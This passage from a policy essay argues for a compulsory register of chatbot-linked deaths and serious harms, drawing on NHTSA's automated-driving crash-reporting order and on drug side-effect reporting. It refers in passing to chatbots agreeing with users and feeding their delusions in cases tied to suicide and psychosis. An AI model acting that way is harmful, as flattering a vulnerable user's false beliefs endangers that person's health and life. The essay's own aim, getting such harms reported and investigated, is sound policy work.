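These gaps suggest a broader law. It could require a company to report within 15 days of learning that a user had died, been hospitalized or seriously hurt somebody, if its records showed that the user had recently discussed suicide, delusions or violence with the chatbot. An independent authority would examine each case and publish a short, anonymous entry in a register.

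The main argument for such a register is that the company received the messages first in every conversation case described so far, yet the public waited 137 days to hear about Adam Raine and 331 days to hear about Luca Cella Walker. A register also wouldn't depend on a family willing to sue, a reporter with months to spare or an insider prepared to risk a job. It could cover users in countries where few reporters write about chatbots, and small companion apps that newspapers ignore. If every company used the same definitions, people could compare ChatGPT with Gemini or Character.AI.

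*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that because AI changes so fast, governments risk passing bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. In its view, a duty to report is a sensible response because it produces the evidence that later rules will need.

Requiring only companies to report would not be enough, because they often don't know what happened to a user. OpenAI had Sophie Rottenberg's messages, but there is no sign that anyone there knew she had died. Relatives, doctors and coroners would also need a way to tell the company or the authority. SB 1119 creates part of such a system. From July 2027, anyone can report a risk to a child directly to the company, and by 2028 the Attorney General must set up a way for consumers to complain. But the company doesn't have to pass reports on, and the law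 doesn't require the Attorney General to publish complaints. Reporters may have to request them, as Gizmodo did with complaints to the FTC.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that nobody can say what counts as harm, or whether the chatbot caused it. In April 2026 a group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it. Their letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill's standard for emotional harm "incredibly difficult to interpret" because children differ so much in age and resilience. The criticism is fair, since even clinicians disagreed about Brooks, and a compliance officer would find such a case harder.

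But a reporting duty doesn't have to include that judgment. A company can establish that a user died and had discussed suicide with its chatbot the week before, and investigators can then determine whether the chatbot was to blame. The rule would work only if each entry stated clearly that the cause was unproven, since the OECD's entries show how easily an allegation comes to be treated as fact. It would still miss slow harms, such as dependence, which don't produce a definite event. Regular totals or surveys would suit those better.

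Companies afraid of a fine might also report everything. More than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT, and if OpenAI reported every case, no authority could read all the reports. Limiting the duty to deaths, hospital stays and serious injuries would greatly reduce the number. At average rates, roughly 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year. If OpenAI heard about one in 100 of these deaths, or 720 a year, and all of those users had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, it would file about 14 reports a week, which a small team could handle. Many of those reports would describe deaths in which ChatGPT played no part, and investigators would need some of these for comparison.

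Privacy is harder to deal with. The reports would contain some of the most intimate things people have written, and the dead can't consent to sharing them. Removing names might not be enough, because neighbours could recognise a 16-year-old from a small town by the date of death. SB 243 avoids the problem by banning all personal information from its reports, but that makes them useless for investigating a case.

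A register could let investigators see the conversation under strict rules, while the public entry gave only the product, the type of harm, an age range and the year. Families could add more. This would expose much less than the present system, in which bereaved parents often have to publish their child's messages to get anyone to act. Some families would still object to officials reading the messages, and it isn't obvious that the public interest should always outweigh their wishes.

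The trade associations' best argument is that if companies had to publish detailed safety assessments, those documents would become "fodder for litigation", and staff would stop being frank in them. The same could happen with incident reports. If a report admitted that a safeguard failed because the company had removed it to increase use, the family's lawyer would read that to a jury.

Lawmakers could bar lawyers from using an incident report in court while leaving the chat logs and internal emails available. Families who sue could still get all the evidence they can get now, and engineers could explain a failure without their explanation being used against the company. The protection shouldn't go much further. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests altogether and requires its annual report to be anonymised, so the public may never learn which company's model caused a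 disaster.

Requiring companies to report only the incidents they know about would reward them for not looking, as would a duty to report users to the police. Lawmakers could instead require every company to check a random sample of conversations, using fixed definitions, and let auditors repeat the check. Companies would then gain less from not looking, but they would have to read more of their users' private conversations. This loss of privacy seems acceptable if the sample is small and the software keeps only labels, though people who believe that private chats should stay private will disagree.

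Cost is a weaker objection to incident reports than to audits. The trade associations complained that companies audited under European law had spent millions of dollars, and that each audit began as soon as the last one ended. SB 1119 partly addresses this complaint by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption helps start-ups, but it leaves out the obscure companion apps that reporters are least likely to investigate. A duty to report incidents could cover small companies at little cost, because a start-up whose chatbot has hurt nobody would have no incidents to report.

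The associations also asked lawmakers to wait and learn from SB 243 before adding new rules. But the law's first reports, due from July 2027, will contain only referral counts and descriptions of procedures. They are a weak reason to wait because they won't give lawmakers evidence of harm, including whether any users have died.

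## What compulsory reporting achieved for car crashes and drug side effects

The laws on AI reporting are too new to show whether a legal duty can bring incidents to light as journalists have been doing, but two older schemes offer some evidence. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects for decades. Manufacturers must report those they learn of, but reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients.

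### What the crash order added

NHTSA's order covers two kinds of system. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving.

Before the order, NHTSA learned of these crashes from news stories, owners' complaints and companies that chose to contact it, according to its *Summary Report* (2022). An older compulsory scheme was little help. Manufacturers had to report a death under that scheme only if somebody had already alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The reports came in quarterly and didn't identify cars with automated features.

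NHTSA could still see a pattern in these patchy sources. By August 2021 it knew of eleven crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes, nearly all of them before the order. It opened an investigation, which its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes.

The order increased the volume of crash reports. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or an airbag went off. By 15 May 2022 they had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, at least six of them fatal, and NHTSA counted another 130 involving automated driving. From 2016 to mid-2022 the agency had sent its own teams to only 34 suspected driver-assistance crashes, according to South China Morning Post's *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*.

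CarExpert reported that carmakers had learned of 258 of the 392 crashes from data the cars sent back and of 139 from complaints or claims, with some crashes counted under both. They learned of very few through the press. NHTSA found out through the order in March 2022 that a Tesla had hit a police vehicle in El Paso in 2020.

In December 2023 the Autopilot investigation led Tesla to recall every model equipped with the system, and Tesla conceded that the system's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes, 510 of them reported under the order. NHTSA drew much the same conclusions from those 510 as from the other 446, which went back to 2018 and which it had studied in more depth. The reports strengthened the case against Autopilot, but NHTSA had suspected the fault before it received them.

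Other investigations did begin with reports made under the order. Four reported crashes led NHTSA to examine how Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, performs in glare, fog and dust. The best example of a fast response came after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation on the day of the filing. The agency did not need a lawsuit, a leaked document or a news story to learn of the crash.

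| Investigation | What prompted it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at emergency scenes, August 2021 | Eleven crashes, nearly all from before the order | Recall in December 2023 |
| FSD in poor visibility, October 2024 | Reports under the order | NHTSA moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026 |
| FSD breaking traffic laws, 2025 | 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order, 4 news stories | NHTSA demanded detailed data in December 2025 |
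| Waymo cars and school buses, October 2025 | A news story | Recall in December 2025 |
| Waymo car striking a child, January 2026 | A report under the order | Investigation opened within five days |

### The school bus that nobody hit

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing to let children off. Waymo didn't have to report this because the car hit nobody. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that the agency learned of the incident from the media. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

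In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026, so the update may not have solved the problem.

The order had been in force for four years by then, and Waymo is one of the companies best equipped to comply with it. The regulator still learned of a dangerous fault from a news story, because the order requires companies to report only crashes. The investigation into FSD's traffic violations shows the same limitation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists more than four times as many complaints as reports under the order, probably because running a red light usually doesn't end in a crash.

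### Late reports and looser rules

Even a crash that clearly has to be reported may take a long time to reach the regulator. One crash in the poor-visibility investigation killed someone on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). That delay of 212 days was longer than the 137 days it took the public to hear about Adam Raine. The deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so the delay alone doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rules. The day after it filed the report, Tesla began work on an update to the system that detects poor visibility.

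In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous reports that arrived "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA could at least detect the delays, because every report must give the date of the crash. It can also seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

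The rules had changed two months earlier. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, many of which previously had to be reported within one day. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing, or some minor crashes involving automated driving. When several companies are involved in a crash, usually only one must report it.

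NHTSA had sensible reasons for the changes. Its staff often didn't follow up a one-day report for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes anyway. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, complained that the changes dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that under-report. But the order could have been scrapped altogether, as one of the incoming president's transition teams had reportedly recommended. In 2026 NHTSA decided to keep it in its current form. The agency expects about 110 companies to file a total of about 9,600 reports a year, each taking two hours, at a combined cost of roughly $2.4 million in staff time.

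The changes make it harder to see a trend. A drop in driver-assistance reports after June 2025 could mean that fewer cars are crashing, or that crashes in which a car was towed but nothing more serious happened are no longer counted.

### Why better-connected cars look more dangerous

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes a year. One gets data from its cars and learns of 900, while the other waits for owners to call and learns of 200. The first would look four and a half times as dangerous because it had better telemetry.

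In the first release, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda for 68, The Drive reported. Tesla's cars send back much more data than most, and NHTSA warned readers not to treat the figures as representative. The agency later called Tesla an "industry outlier" based on a comparison of different systems' designs and a study of individual crashes, not on Tesla's crash total.

Even Tesla's data have large gaps. Its cars mostly alert the company to a crash when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. A damaged antenna or a weak phone signal can also stop the alert.

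NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies also don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Without miles driven, readers of the public files can't convert the crash counts into rates. NHTSA can demand mileage once it has opened an investigation, and in December 2025 it asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD switched on.

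Reporters can still use those files. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), written in November, covers deaths identified from the filings. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of what happened, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. The public may therefore learn that someone died in a certain month with the system on, but still need a reporter to find out how it happened.

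### Side effects that never reach the regulator

Reporting of drug side effects depends on people telling the manufacturer or the regulator when a patient falls ill. If nobody does, the manufacturer's duty to report is useless.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not reached it, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

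If a regulator receives 60 reports of a side effect, the true number of cases would be about 330 at the lower end of that range, 1,000 at the median and 3,000 at the upper end. Half of the studies fell outside the range, so a regulator can't multiply its reports by a standard factor to get the total.

Most serious reactions also went unreported in these studies. In general practice studies that compared serious reactions with all reactions, the median underreporting rate was 80% for serious ones and 95% overall. In comparable hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. Underreporting is still a major limitation of voluntary systems, according to *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023). That review examines why professionals don't report and doesn't give a new rate.

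### New Zealand's thyroid scare

Publicity can have the opposite effect and flood a reporting system. About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking thyroxine, a thyroid hormone replacement, and Eltroxin was the only brand the government paid for. In 2007 its maker moved production from Canada to Germany. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the tablets looked different and had different inert ingredients.

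New Zealand's monitoring centre received 14 reports of side effects from Eltroxin in the 30 years before the tablets changed, and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after. Independent tests found that the new tablets contained what they should and delivered the drug as the old ones had. A small minority of patients may have absorbed a little more or less of the drug, but that can't explain why the rate of reports rose nearly 2,000-fold.

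The news coverage explains much more. In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared daily reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories.

| Television story | Median reports a day before | Median reports a day after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 (could be chance) |

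After the second story, only reports of the symptoms mentioned on television rose significantly. Reports were also more common in regions with heavier coverage. Three regions whose local newspapers covered the story heavily had 22% of the population but 41% of the reports. Auckland, where the media showed less interest, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports.

These patients' symptoms may have been real. Tiredness, weight gain and headaches are common, and someone who has just heard that a new pill causes them may blame the pill. Expecting harm can also cause real symptoms, which doctors call the nocebo effect.

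Patients' reports also gave journalists a story, the coverage prompted more reports, and the larger number made a better story. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September 2008. Public pressure then led the government to approve two other brands, even though the pill named in the reports had passed its tests. By November the monthly figure had fallen to 21.

The same thing happened about ten years later, when New Zealand patients switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that monthly reports of side effects rose from six before any coverage to 79 while television was covering the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, a symptom the bulletins had mentioned, rose in particular.

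A reporting system for chatbots would get the same surges. After a widely read story about a teenager's death, some families would recognise a real harm for the first time, as the British sign-maker "Jim" did when he read about other people's delusions. Others would blame a chatbot for an unrelated illness. A count of reports can't separate the two groups. But unlike the New Zealand regulators, investigators would have a dated record of the conversation. They could check what the chatbot had written before the story came out, although they would still have to work out whether it had done any harm.

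### Looking for unusual pairs

Drug regulators have a clever way of using reports even though most cases are missing and nobody knows exactly how many people take each drug. They look for a symptom that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. In this invented example, the symptom is blurred vision:

| | Blurred vision | Other symptoms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
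| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Blurred vision appears in 10% of the new drug's reports and 1% of the reports on other drugs. Dividing one by the other gives the *proportional reporting ratio*:

(20 / 200) / (100 / 10,000) = 10

If the new drug were like the others, about two of its 200 reports would mention blurred vision, but 20 do. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when there are at least three cases, at least twice as many as expected, and a statistical test suggests that the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

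Underreporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all drugs and reactions equally, because both percentages stay the same even if doctors report only 6% of reactions. Publicity can inflate the ratio. Suppose only two of the new drug's first 200 reports had mentioned blurred vision, for a ratio of one. A television story about blurred vision then brings in 100 more reports, 60 of which mention it. The share rises to 62 in 300 and the ratio to about 21, though the drug's effects haven't changed. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, starting with the reports that came in before the broadcast.

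The method could help with obscure companion apps, whose user numbers are often unknown. If 15 of an app's 50 reports (30%) described dependence, compared with 5% of the reports on all other chatbots, the ratio would be six, and a regulator would have a reason to look at the app even if no newspaper had covered it. This would require a database that accepted complaints of every kind, recorded them in the same way and identified the version of the chatbot. Databases built from news stories can't support this comparison well, because editors have already picked out the dramatic cases.

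The ratio can also miss a harm that all the products share, because it only shows how one differs from the rest. This matters more for chatbots than for drugs. Regulators can compare a drug with thousands of others that work in different ways, but there are only a few leading chatbots, and several of them have shown the same tendency to agree with users. If they all fed delusions equally, every ratio would be about one.

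### Crashes, prescriptions and conversations

A crash happens at a particular moment, so the order's 30-second window can tie the system to the harm without anyone having to prove that the system caused it. There is no obvious equivalent for chatbots. Allan Brooks's delusion grew over three weeks, and Sewell Setzer talked to his chatbot for months. So many people use chatbots that a rule covering every death within a week of chatbot use would bring in a huge number of unrelated deaths.

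Carmakers and chatbot makers also have different evidence about an incident. Good telemetry can show a carmaker that an airbag has gone off, which is close to a report of the harm itself, but it may show little about what the driver was doing. A chatbot's maker has the whole conversation but often never learns of the harm.

When a drug causes a side effect, a doctor has usually prescribed it, knows when the patient started treatment and may see the patient again. Even so, about 94% of side effects go unreported. A chatbot user has no prescriber, and the Danish records suggest that a psychiatrist who treats that user later may never ask about chatbots. Reporting of chatbot harms is therefore unlikely to be more complete.

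The crash order's definition of "notice" would transfer easily to chatbots. It includes complaints, lawsuits and media reports, whether or not the company has verified them. Under such a rule, Brooks's messages to OpenAI's customer support would have been enough to trigger the reporting deadline, if the law covered his kind of harm.

Slow harms such as dependence would still go unreported, as the school bus incident in Atlanta did, because they involve no event that the company must report.
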